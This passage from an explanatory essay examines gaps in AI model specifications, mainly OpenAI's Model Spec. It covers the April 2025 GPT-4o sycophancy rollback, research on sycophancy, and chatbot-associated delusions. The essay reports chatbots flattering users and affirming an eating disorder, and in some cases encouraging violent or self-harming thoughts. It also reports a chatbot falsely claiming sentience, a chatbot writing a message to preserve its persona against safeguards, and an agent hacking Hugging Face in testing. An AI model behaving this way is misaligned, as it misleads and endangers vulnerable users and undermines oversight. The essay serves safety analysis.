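# Hazards left out of language model specifications until incidents exposed them

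## What a model specification is and how a hazard can escape it

A model specification is a document in which the developer of a language model describes how the model should behave, including which requests it should refuse, whose instructions take priority when they conflict, what tone it should take and how careful it should be when it acts on a computer. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn their behaviour in training, first from large amounts of text and then from feedback, so a developer who wants a particular behaviour has to describe it and then try to train the model towards it. The best-known specifications are OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which dates from 2023 and had grown to around 80 pages by January 2026, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's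 'Constitution' with sharper focus on ethics and safety*.

When some of the worst harms linked to language models happened, the developers' specifications covered them weakly or not at all. Chatbots flattered their users, agreed with delusions, took the place of human company and talked with teenagers about suicide. Models with access to other people's systems deleted data. Developers then rewrote their specifications. This raises the question of whether the kind of analysis that engineers carry out on an aircraft or a chemical plant, before anyone depends on it, would have produced the new clauses in time.

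### Purpose and authority levels

OpenAI published the first Model Spec on 8 May 2024. In the accompanying post, *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), it divided the contents into broad objectives (such as benefiting humanity), rules (such as complying with the law) and default behaviours (such as assuming good intentions), and warned that the draft was not exhaustive.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published nearly two years later, explains more fully what the document is for. A public specification helps people outside the company tell whether a strange answer is a fault or an intended feature, and it gives research, product, policy and legal staff a common vocabulary. The model usually lacks full information about the user's situation, and specific guidance partly makes up for that. The specification also provides a standard for measuring the model's behaviour,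 and OpenAI has the ambitious aim of making it "a complete list of high-level policies relevant for evaluation and measurement". If people write their tests from this list, a hazard missing from it will probably be missing from the tests too.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opens with an overview mainly for human readers, and most of the rest is direct instructions to the model. Each clause (a rule, default or principle) has an authority level that determines who may override it. From strongest to weakest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline. OpenAI calls this arrangement the chain of command. The present order dates from September 2025. Before that, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the top level was called platform and had the same rank as system.

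Root clauses hold in every conversation, and neither developers nor users can override system-level clauses. A developer is a person or company that builds a product on OpenAI's model, and its instructions outrank the user's. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level clause, but a hint in the context can override a guideline. Guidelines mostly concern tone and style. OpenAI illustrates the difference with two requests. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should follow the safety rule. If a user asks the model to "roast" him, it should generally set aside its lower-ranking policy against abuse and comply.

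The Spec contains a fairly small set of hard rules (root and system) and a larger set of defaults. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions on contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, breaking the law, and undermining the chain of command. OpenAI tries to keep them few because they can limit intellectual freedom and because it expects AI to become something like basic infrastructure. That is reasonable, but it makes a harm that looks like ordinary pleasant conversation a poor candidate for a hard rule until somebody has shown how bad it can get. OpenAI's norm against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests, is a default. The Spec's section on human relationships is now root level, but it did not exist before October 2025.

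### One clause, from text to monitoring

Writing a clause is the first of several steps, and a hazard can get past every one of them, as the clause on side effects shows. OpenAI added it in September 2025, citing the release of ChatGPT Agent and related research. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running code, browsing or making purchases. A side effect is a change it makes to the world beyond what its task called for. Broadly, the clause calls for agents to minimize irreversible actions, disclose them, and prefer approaches that can be undone. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might delete the only copy of a file.

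The first place a specification can fail is its text. Before September 2025 the Spec had no section under this heading. Even with it, the model has to weigh caution about side effects against other aims, which OpenAI says include finishing the task quickly and effectively. An agent that deletes a large, apparently forgotten folder may or may not have struck the right balance. The clause's authority level also matters. In October 2026 OpenAI made it a user-level principle. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the old and new versions and regretted the change, describing it as a demotion from root, but also relayed an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice given what users could already do.

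Next, developers have to turn the words into a training signal. In 2024 OpenAI planned to use the Spec as guidance for researchers and trainers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers like those rated highly. The model is trained on the ratings rather than on the Spec's wording. A rater who sees a tidy disk and a confident summary, but no list of deleted files, will reward the wrong conduct.

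OpenAI has been fairly open about how often this step goes wrong, and gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Spec. Training may lag behind the latest text. It can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the text, which the company treats as a serious bug. It can never cover every situation, because real use includes many unusual cases that only appear at scale. And a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Our disk-cleaning agent could fail in any of these ways even if its specification contained a good clause.

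Developers then test the model in situations that somebody thought of and score what it does. OpenAI's public suite, Model Spec Evals, uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible. If the examples for the side-effects clause involve only emails and shopping, a model can pass them all and still wipe a disk.

A hazard can also escape when a company decides whether to release a model. A blocking evaluation is a test that a model must pass before release, and a test blocks only if someone has decided in advance that it will. Otherwise the company considers a bad score alongside other factors, such as the launch date and the good scores. Blocking tests can also miss the problem. OpenAI recorded that in June 2025 it withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model, less than a week after deploying it, after automated monitoring detected an increase in content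 flags. The update was meant to improve the length of answers. Any checks OpenAI had run beforehand had not stopped the release.

Monitoring worked in that case, but it can only catch what somebody has built a detector for. OpenAI can see a jump in flagged content, but it probably can't see that a folder is missing from a user's laptop, at least until the user complains. It probably also can't see that a conversation is harming a user who enjoys it.

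A hazard can also lie outside this path. OpenAI stresses that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory and custom instructions, as well as monitoring and policy enforcement. If a hazard arises from the combination of a long memory and an agreeable model, no single clause may be clearly at fault. The Spec also does not record every internal policy distinction, so a gap in the public text does not prove that OpenAI's staff had no rule of their own.

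### Losses, hazards and four kinds of gap

Safety engineers distinguish between losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that people want to avoid, such as the injury or death of a lift passenger. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in bad surrounding conditions, such as a lift moving with its doors open. This movement harms nobody if the landing is empty, but it can kill someone who is stepping in. The distinction is useful because the designer cannot control who steps in or when, but can control the doors and the motor.

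A requirement states what the system must or must never do to avoid the hazard. For the lift, it could be that the motor must not run unless the door switch shows that the doors are closed. Traceability is a recorded link from each hazard to the requirement that addresses it, and on to the test that checks the requirement. In the lift's file, the entry "moves with doors open" points to the motor rule, which points to a yearly check in which a technician holds the door open and presses a button. If someone proposes to drop the check, the file shows which hazard it guards against. After an accident, investigators can follow the links to find which step failed.

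Hazard analysis is a structured search for hazards before a system is used, and its results fill the first column of such a file. In a model specification, the clauses serve as the requirements. OpenAI has published part of the other columns in Model Spec Evals, which link test scenarios to assertions in its Model Spec. Its March 2026 account of how it writes the Spec does not describe a list of hazards from which the clauses derive.

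This section distinguishes four ways in which the links can be defective. With a *missing clause*, the specification contains nothing about the hazard, as when the lift's rule book never mentions doors. A *narrow clause* exists, but its wording does not cover the situation that caused the harm. The motor rule above is narrow because a worn brake can let the lift sink with its doors open while the motor is off. A *permissive clause* expressly allows the harmful behaviour, as when the rule book lets caretakers run the lift with open doors to move furniture. An *untested clause* may be sound on paper, but no blocking evaluation checks it, as when the technician tests the alarm bell every year but not the door.

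Sorting real incidents into these categories takes some judgement. An objective as broad as benefiting humanity can be read to cover every hazard, and then no clause is ever missing. Under OpenAI's own drafting standard, a rule has substance if a reader can take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. A general aspiration fails that test, so it should not count as a clause about any particular hazard. A default that a user can switch off is permissive only if the text allows the harmful conduct itself. One incident can also involve several gaps, such as a narrow clause that was never tested.

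### Versions of the Model Spec and the reasons for revising it

To decide which gap was open at the time of an incident, one has to know which version was in force:

- 8 May 2024: first draft, made up of objectives, rules and defaults.
- 12 February 2025: major expansion, with new guidance against over-agreeable answers.
- April 2025: a revision with no entry in OpenAI's release notes.
- 12 September 2025: root becomes the top authority level; clauses for agents arrive.
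- 27 October 2025: the self-harm section now extends to delusions and mania; a new root-level section concerns real-world ties.
- 18 December 2025: new principles for users aged 13 to 17.
- 18 August 2026: clarifications on relational interactions with teenagers and on false premises; a new section on capabilities and limits.
- 29 October 2026: reorganisation around five values; side effects become a user-level matter.

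The OpenAI release notes confirm the four versions from September 2025 to August 2026. The earlier versions are less well documented. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced the February version, which ran to 63 pages according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. OpenAI also said in February that it would no longer publish a blog post for every update, which may be why there is so little documentation of the April revision. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* covers the latest version, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarised its changelog, including the new level for side effects.

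OpenAI attributed the October 2026 reorganisation to the growing abilities of its models and the importance of what they now do. The broadcaster CNA reported that it followed growing scrutiny after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Both accounts can be true, and the timing alone does not show that the hack led to the reorganisation.

According to OpenAI's March 2026 account, most updates to its Model Spec come from recurring inputs. One is public feedback about confusions, edge cases and failures, in the text or in the models' behaviour. Another is the patterns of problems that staff notice during development and testing. Changes in higher-level behaviour and safety policy also lead to updates, as do new capabilities and products, which led to the rules for autonomous agents and for users under 18.

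The list does not include hazard analysis. Two of the inputs could in principle reveal a hazard before it hurts anyone, because internal testing happens before release and a new product is an obvious occasion to ask what might go wrong with it. But neither noticing patterns in tests nor keeping the text up to date with a product requires a systematic search for the ways a system can cause losses. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present, which leaves little room for hazards that take longer to develop. It also compares its approach to a constitution that case law fills out over time, and case law develops only after cases arise.

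OpenAI may still do this work, although its account does not mention a hazard analysis. The company wrote only that the listed inputs drive *most* updates, and it describes much of the drafting as translation, which condenses wider work on behaviour, safety and policy into simpler language. A hazard analysis could be part of that wider work and reach the Spec as a policy change.

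## Sycophancy: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. Complaints about flattery started at once. Late on Sunday the company edited the system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. These dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. The company had published a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, earlier that week.

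Users posted screenshots of what the updated model wrote. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) reproduces its answer to someone who had proposed selling, literally, "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and, by the user's account, recommended putting $30,000 into it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives more examples. When one user remarked that ChatGPT had become too sycophantic, it replied that pointing this out showed unusual self-awareness. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder, wrote of embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations celebrating this. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

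Many of these users were joking or testing the model, so the screenshots show what it would do without showing that it had hurt anyone. But someone could seriously propose the same business plan during a manic episode. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company saw possible risks to mental health.

### The clause in force

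The Model Spec in force that week was dated 11 April, thirteen days before the rollout began. In a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", OpenAI wrote that the model's job is to help people, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". On factual questions, the substance of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user". When people ask for criticism of their ideas or work, it should behave like "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

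In one of the worked examples that come after the rule, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating McRib fries in a hotel room. The good answer finds something to like, suggests an improvement and mentions that the poem doesn't keep to the traditional 5-7-5 pattern, while the bad answer only praises it. Anyone who has read this example can see that the reply about the novelty gift broke the rule, so the rule was specific enough to judge replies by.

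The sycophancy clause was set at user level, so explicit instructions could override it. This makes the eating disorder example harder to judge than the business plan, because the user in the eating disorder example had asked for affirmations and the user with the business plan had not. Arguably, asking for affirmations overrode the clause and left other safety rules to deal with the request.

The examples under the heading are also rather mild. They concern a definition, a poem and a preference between presidents, and none involves a user's plan to do something harmful. An example elsewhere in the Spec comes closer. A user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, and the model should not simply assure him that she will. So the clause might have been a little narrow, but its wording covered the conduct that people complained about most.

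The main gap was that the clause was untested. OpenAI admitted that it had no deployment evaluations specifically tracking sycophancy, although sycophancy was "something the Model Spec explicitly discourages". It had strong tests for other parts of the Spec, such as which instructions the model follows when they conflict. OpenAI also warned in the Spec's overview that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec.

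### How training produced the flattery

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI trains the underlying model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec, and whether users like it. How these signals are weighted matters because a model that can't satisfy all of them will drift towards those with the most weight.

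The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI came to believe that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

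It may seem odd that several good changes could add up to a bad one, but simple arithmetic can produce this result. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Suppose that a candid answer to this question scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average:

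R = w × primary + (1 − w) × approval

With w at 0.8, the candid answer outscores the flattering one by 0.72 to 0.58. Suppose that two changes each lower w by 0.1. After either change alone, w is 0.7 and the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.62. After both, w is 0.6 and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64. An engineer who tested each change alone would have seen the candid answer score higher both times. The numbers are invented, and real training involves more than two signals, but the example shows why testing the changes separately was not enough.

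OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and some parts of it are better supported than others. In its first account, the company had already blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, likewise reported that internal teams traced the fault to overweighting exchanges that users had liked. The role of memory is much less clear. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The company also did not describe any experiment in which it removed the changes one by one, the obvious way to find out how much each contributed.

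### What the release checks showed

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release, including offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared sets of prompts. The evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI later conceded that these tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying related behaviour, including mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

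The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on direct harm by malicious users and also covered high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. A request for an opinion on a business plan fits neither category, so an extremely sycophantic model could pass even if the tests worked as intended. OpenAI was extending its tests to hallucination (confidently stating false things) and deception, but it had mostly used those to track general progress, not to block releases.

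In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people were also more likely to come back daily with this version, which the company called HH internally.

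The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of evidence that had helped cause the fault. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, then training on thumbs-up data will produce a flattering model, which will also do well in a test that counts thumbs-up ratings. The test could show that people enjoyed the answers but not whether the answers were honest or good for them, and a more sycophantic model might have scored even higher.

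The remaining checks were spot checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Experienced model designers who know the Spec well talk to a new model and judge, among other things, whether it reflects the Spec's values. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. No other check compared the model's behaviour in conversation with the Spec's values, even loosely, and no other check picked up the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to positive metrics than to the impression of a few experts and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

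Accounts differ on how clearly testers had identified the problem. According to OpenAI, staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team thought HH seemed off, was too eager to keep conversations going, and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

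Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became a formal test result. But if the employees are right, the company had more than a vague feeling to go on when it decided to release the model. The sources are anonymous, which is a reason for some caution. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* repeats the story that management overrode an internal warning, but it relies on the New York Times and does not independently confirm it. The DeepLearning.AI article says testers were told to focus on tone and style, which goes further than anything OpenAI wrote.

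### What was already known about sycophancy

OpenAI could not plausibly have regarded sycophancy as a new hazard. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that in 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra distinguished between models that are "saints", "schemers" and "sycophants", the last of which tell people what they want to hear. In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not train sycophancy away, and might actively encourage models to keep it. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that assistants trained on human feedback were easily swayed, gave biased feedback, copied users' mistakes and adapted their answers to users' beliefs.

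These studies described fairly precisely what could happen if a company gave more weight to users' approval. Anthropic had also built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and some experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries they were astounded that OpenAI had nothing comparable in place three years later. OpenAI was working on such evaluations at the time, but they weren't ready.

Much less was known about how sycophancy affects users. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model would agree with a stated claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a broader behavior they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by replying "You did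 what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

The researchers first gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some were ordinary requests for advice, some described harmful actions such as forging a signature, and 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. In one example from KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), a user had left rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins, and a model called this perfectly reasonable.

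Overall, Cheng and colleagues reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The gap is large whether the figure is a ratio or a difference in percentage points. It is probably the latter, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by construction, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested how sycophancy affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read either a sycophantic reply or one that told them they were in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. All participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with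 the non-sycophantic one.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effect on willingness to repair was considerably smaller when people talked about their own lives, but it did not disappear. In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one.

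The experiments had no neutral condition, so their results don't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism in the comparison group. They also measured ratings and intentions after one brief encounter, not what people went on to do, and participants did not use the April version of GPT-4o. The study is therefore good evidence that sycophantic advice can shift people's judgement, but it doesn't measure how much damage the update did during the few days it was live.

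The study explains the A/B test results rather well. Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted the model more, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. OpenAI had been looking at user preferences and return visits, and a sycophantic model should do well on both.

The experiments also tested the effect of tone, which had worried the testers. A warm, humanlike style had no significant effect on how much people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply endorsed their conduct did. A company could therefore make its chatbot sound less warm and more professional without solving most of the problem.

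### What OpenAI changed afterwards

The rollback was a less complete fix than it seemed. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI restored a late-March version known internally as GG. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept it because reverting further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. However, the DeepLearning.AI article says the restored version was from November 2024, and OpenAI wrote only of "the previous" one. When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it restored the old model for paying subscribers. The Decoder reported that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

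OpenAI's two accounts also promised changes to its process:

- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and look for problems beyond sycophancy;
- allow behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative;
- give more weight to spot checks, and sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" test with interested users;
- weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when collecting feedback;
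- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- let users choose between several default personalities.

The best evidence that OpenAI followed through comes from its evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, reports results from a sycophancy test in which lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons at length 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less prevalent among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This directly addresses the original mechanism, because the score counteracts user feedback that rewards flattery.

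If a developer uses the same scoring method to train a model and to grade it, the model may learn to score well while remaining sycophantic in ways the method doesn't detect. The measurement on real traffic is partly reassuring because nobody picked the conversations in advance, but it still depends on how someone defined a sycophantic answer. That definition could easily leave out the kind of social sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues studied.

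OpenAI also made progress on some of its other promises. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance. By November 2025 users could choose between personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". The release notes have an entry on the withdrawn o4-mini update, which at least suggests more openness about failed releases.

The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to check, but later reports give some reason to doubt it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure and wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. A company can want both more users and honest answers, but OpenAI already had both aims in April, when it released the sycophantic update.

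The GPT-5 card does not show whether the new test could have stopped a release. Its section on sycophancy gives no score at which OpenAI would hold a model back, and does not mention what the expert testers thought. OpenAI now measures sycophancy, but the published material does not make clear whether it would release a future model that did badly on that test and very well with users.

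## Delusions: chatbots that agreed with false beliefs

Many of the people who shared flattering replies from GPT-4o in April 2025 were joking or testing the model, but others meant what they typed. During 2025, journalists reported on users who had developed false beliefs in long, intense conversations with chatbots, which the press called "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) examines whether the phenomenon should count as a separate clinical condition. The paper defines AI-associated psychosis, which isn't a recognised diagnosis, as the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms associated with intensive or prolonged use of generative AI.

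Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It can involve hallucinations, disordered thought and delusions, which the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 defines as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The reported cases mostly involve delusions without the other symptoms, so some writers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions". *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI delusions" because it names a symptom and leaves the diagnosis open.

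### Chat logs, press reports and lawsuits

The best evidence about individual cases comes from people who handed over their conversations. Moore and colleagues obtained chat logs from 19 users, some through a survey and some through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who say that AI has harmed them emotionally. The researchers published short anonymous summaries, including these three:

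- One user believed that the chatbot was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and concluded that they had to kill OpenAI employees. They declared their love for the chatbot and felt watched. They died by suicide while exchanging messages with it.
- Another user, who engaged in repeated sexual roleplay with a chatbot, asked it for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one. The user pasted it into one conversation after another, revising it along the way, and the chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior".
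- A third user discussed the drug DMT, misdiagnosed mental illness and new discoveries in mathematics and physics, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unify figures from several religions.

A chat log is good evidence of what the user and the chatbot wrote. It is much weaker evidence of what happened outside the chat, although journalists had investigated some of these cases and their reporting matched the logs. A log also can't show what the user would have believed without a chatbot.

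In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers and demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Neither the lawsuits nor the letter amounts to a finding that a chatbot caused anyone's illness.

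In the summer of 2025, OpenAI wrote that there had been instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing" signs of delusion. Landymore noted in *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users* that for more than a month before this, the company had answered reports of AI psychosis with the same stock statement. OpenAI admitted a failure of detection, which is narrower than the plaintiffs' allegation that the product contributed to the harm.

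### Cause, trigger or symptom

A chatbot could be involved in such a case in at least three ways. It could cause a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It could trigger or worsen an illness in someone already vulnerable. Heavy use could instead be a symptom, since a person who is becoming manic may sleep little and want to talk all night, and a chatbot is always available. A transcript could look much the same in all three situations.

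Psychiatrists have long known that delusions incorporate the technology of their day. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper about patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, in one version through invisible wires attached to the bed. This is a reason to expect some delusions about AI even if chatbots were harmless. But unlike the imagined machine, a chatbot replies, and its replies can add to the belief.

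In a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard argued that corresponding with a chatbot feels like talking to a real person even though the user knows it is a machine, and that this tension might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, he has since seen a sharp rise in such cases and wants more research and clear guidelines. The rise is worrying, but it may partly reflect people reporting cases to him because he is known for this warning.

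In *Delusions by design?*, a 2025 preprint, Morrin and colleagues thought chatbots might mirror, validate or amplify delusional content, particularly in vulnerable users, but found it unclear whether a chatbot could produce psychosis in someone with no prior vulnerability. The clinical studies that Moore and colleagues review don't settle this either. Pierre and colleagues described a single patient. Olsen and colleagues searched a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

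Interpreting a number like 38 requires an estimate of how many cases would have occurred without chatbots. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in 2025, so about 160,000 of them would fall ill each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would have used ChatGPT shortly before. Journalists could find hundreds of striking stories among them. Case reports can therefore show that a chatbot affirmed a delusion, but not that chatbots have made delusions more common. To test that, researchers would need to compare similar people who use chatbots to different degrees, ideally from before the illness began.

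Uncertainty about what causes a user's delusions matters less for a model specification than for a court. A friend who tells a frightened man that his neighbours really are spying on him behaves badly whether or not the man was already ill. Likewise, a developer doesn't need to know where a delusion came from to decide that its model should not confirm it.

### How a conversation can strengthen a belief

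The proposed mechanism starts with a tentative idea. For example, a user wonders whether he has noticed a pattern in the digits of pi that nobody has seen before. The model calls this a deep insight and, because it is good at elaborating, names the pattern and suggests three possible applications. The user now has a more detailed idea, and he returns with a stronger claim.

The earlier messages then add to the problem, because a language model writes each reply from the conversation so far, which now contains several confident statements that the pattern exists, some of them written by the model. If the product has a memory feature, it can carry the discovery into a new chat. Meanwhile, the user spends more time with the chatbot and less with people who might tell him he is wrong.

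A little probability shows how powerful this could be. Say the user starts out giving his theory a 5% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 19. He thinks that the chatbot is twice as likely to endorse a true theory as a false one, so each endorsement doubles the odds:

odds after n endorsements = (1/19) × 2ⁿ

After five endorsements he is 63% confident, and after ten he is 98% confident. But if the chatbot would have endorsed the theory whether or not it was true, its endorsements carry no information and he should still be at 5%. He has reasoned correctly from a false assumption about the chatbot. The calculation also counts each repetition as fresh evidence, when the model is largely repeating itself.

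By the same calculation, outside correction has more effect when it comes early. Suppose a friend's scepticism divides the odds by four. After five endorsements, it lowers the user's confidence from 63% to 30%, but after ten, it lowers it only from 98% to 93%. These numbers are invented, and a person in a manic episode does not calmly update probabilities. Still, the example suggests that a user could end up with a badly false belief without starting out irrational.

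Moore and colleagues found much of this pattern in real conversations. They read logs, drew up 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviors, and applied them to 391,562 messages. The chatbots showed markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages.

Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship, and these messages often appeared close to claims that the chatbot was sentient or a person. A sense of relationship may keep people talking, or people who talk for a very long time may end up discussing love and consciousness. The researchers leave both explanations open. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots frequently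 acknowledged the feelings, but in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm.

The researchers could not label that many messages by hand, so they used a Gemini model to score how well each code fitted a message, given the three messages before it. They compared its labels with their own on a sample of 560 messages. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.566 between the model and the researchers and 0.613 among the researchers. The model was therefore about as reliable as a human coder, though the humans often disagreed with each other.

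The selection of participants is a more serious limit. All 19 reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions. The percentages therefore describe conversations that had already gone wrong and can't be read as rates for ordinary chatbot use. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. If those users' chatbots were equally sycophantic, sycophancy alone would explain little of the harm.

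### The rules before October 2025

In the first Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) included a section headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which said the model should inform people without trying to influence them. When facts clashed with this aim, the model should still present them but acknowledge that "the user can believe whatever they want to believe". In OpenAI's example conversation about whether the Earth is flat, the chatbot replies that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT rule book* reported that Luiza Jarovsky, who runs an AI training company, objected at once and called the rule a slippery slope towards dangerous misinformation.

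This comes close to a permissive clause but isn't quite one, because a model that told a user "yes, the newsreader is talking to you" would have broken the rule by failing to present the facts. But OpenAI had written the section for opinions and ordinary mistakes, where leaving people alone is reasonable. The section made no exception for people with delusions, whose situation is different.

By the edition of 11 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) instead used the flat-Earth question as an example of a factual question, on which the model should rely on the positions with the strongest scientific support. This guidance and the sycophancy clause each gave the model a reason not to endorse an imaginary discovery in physics, but both were user-level defaults that an explicit instruction could override. The user who asked a chatbot for a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into new conversations,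 was giving roughly this kind of instruction.

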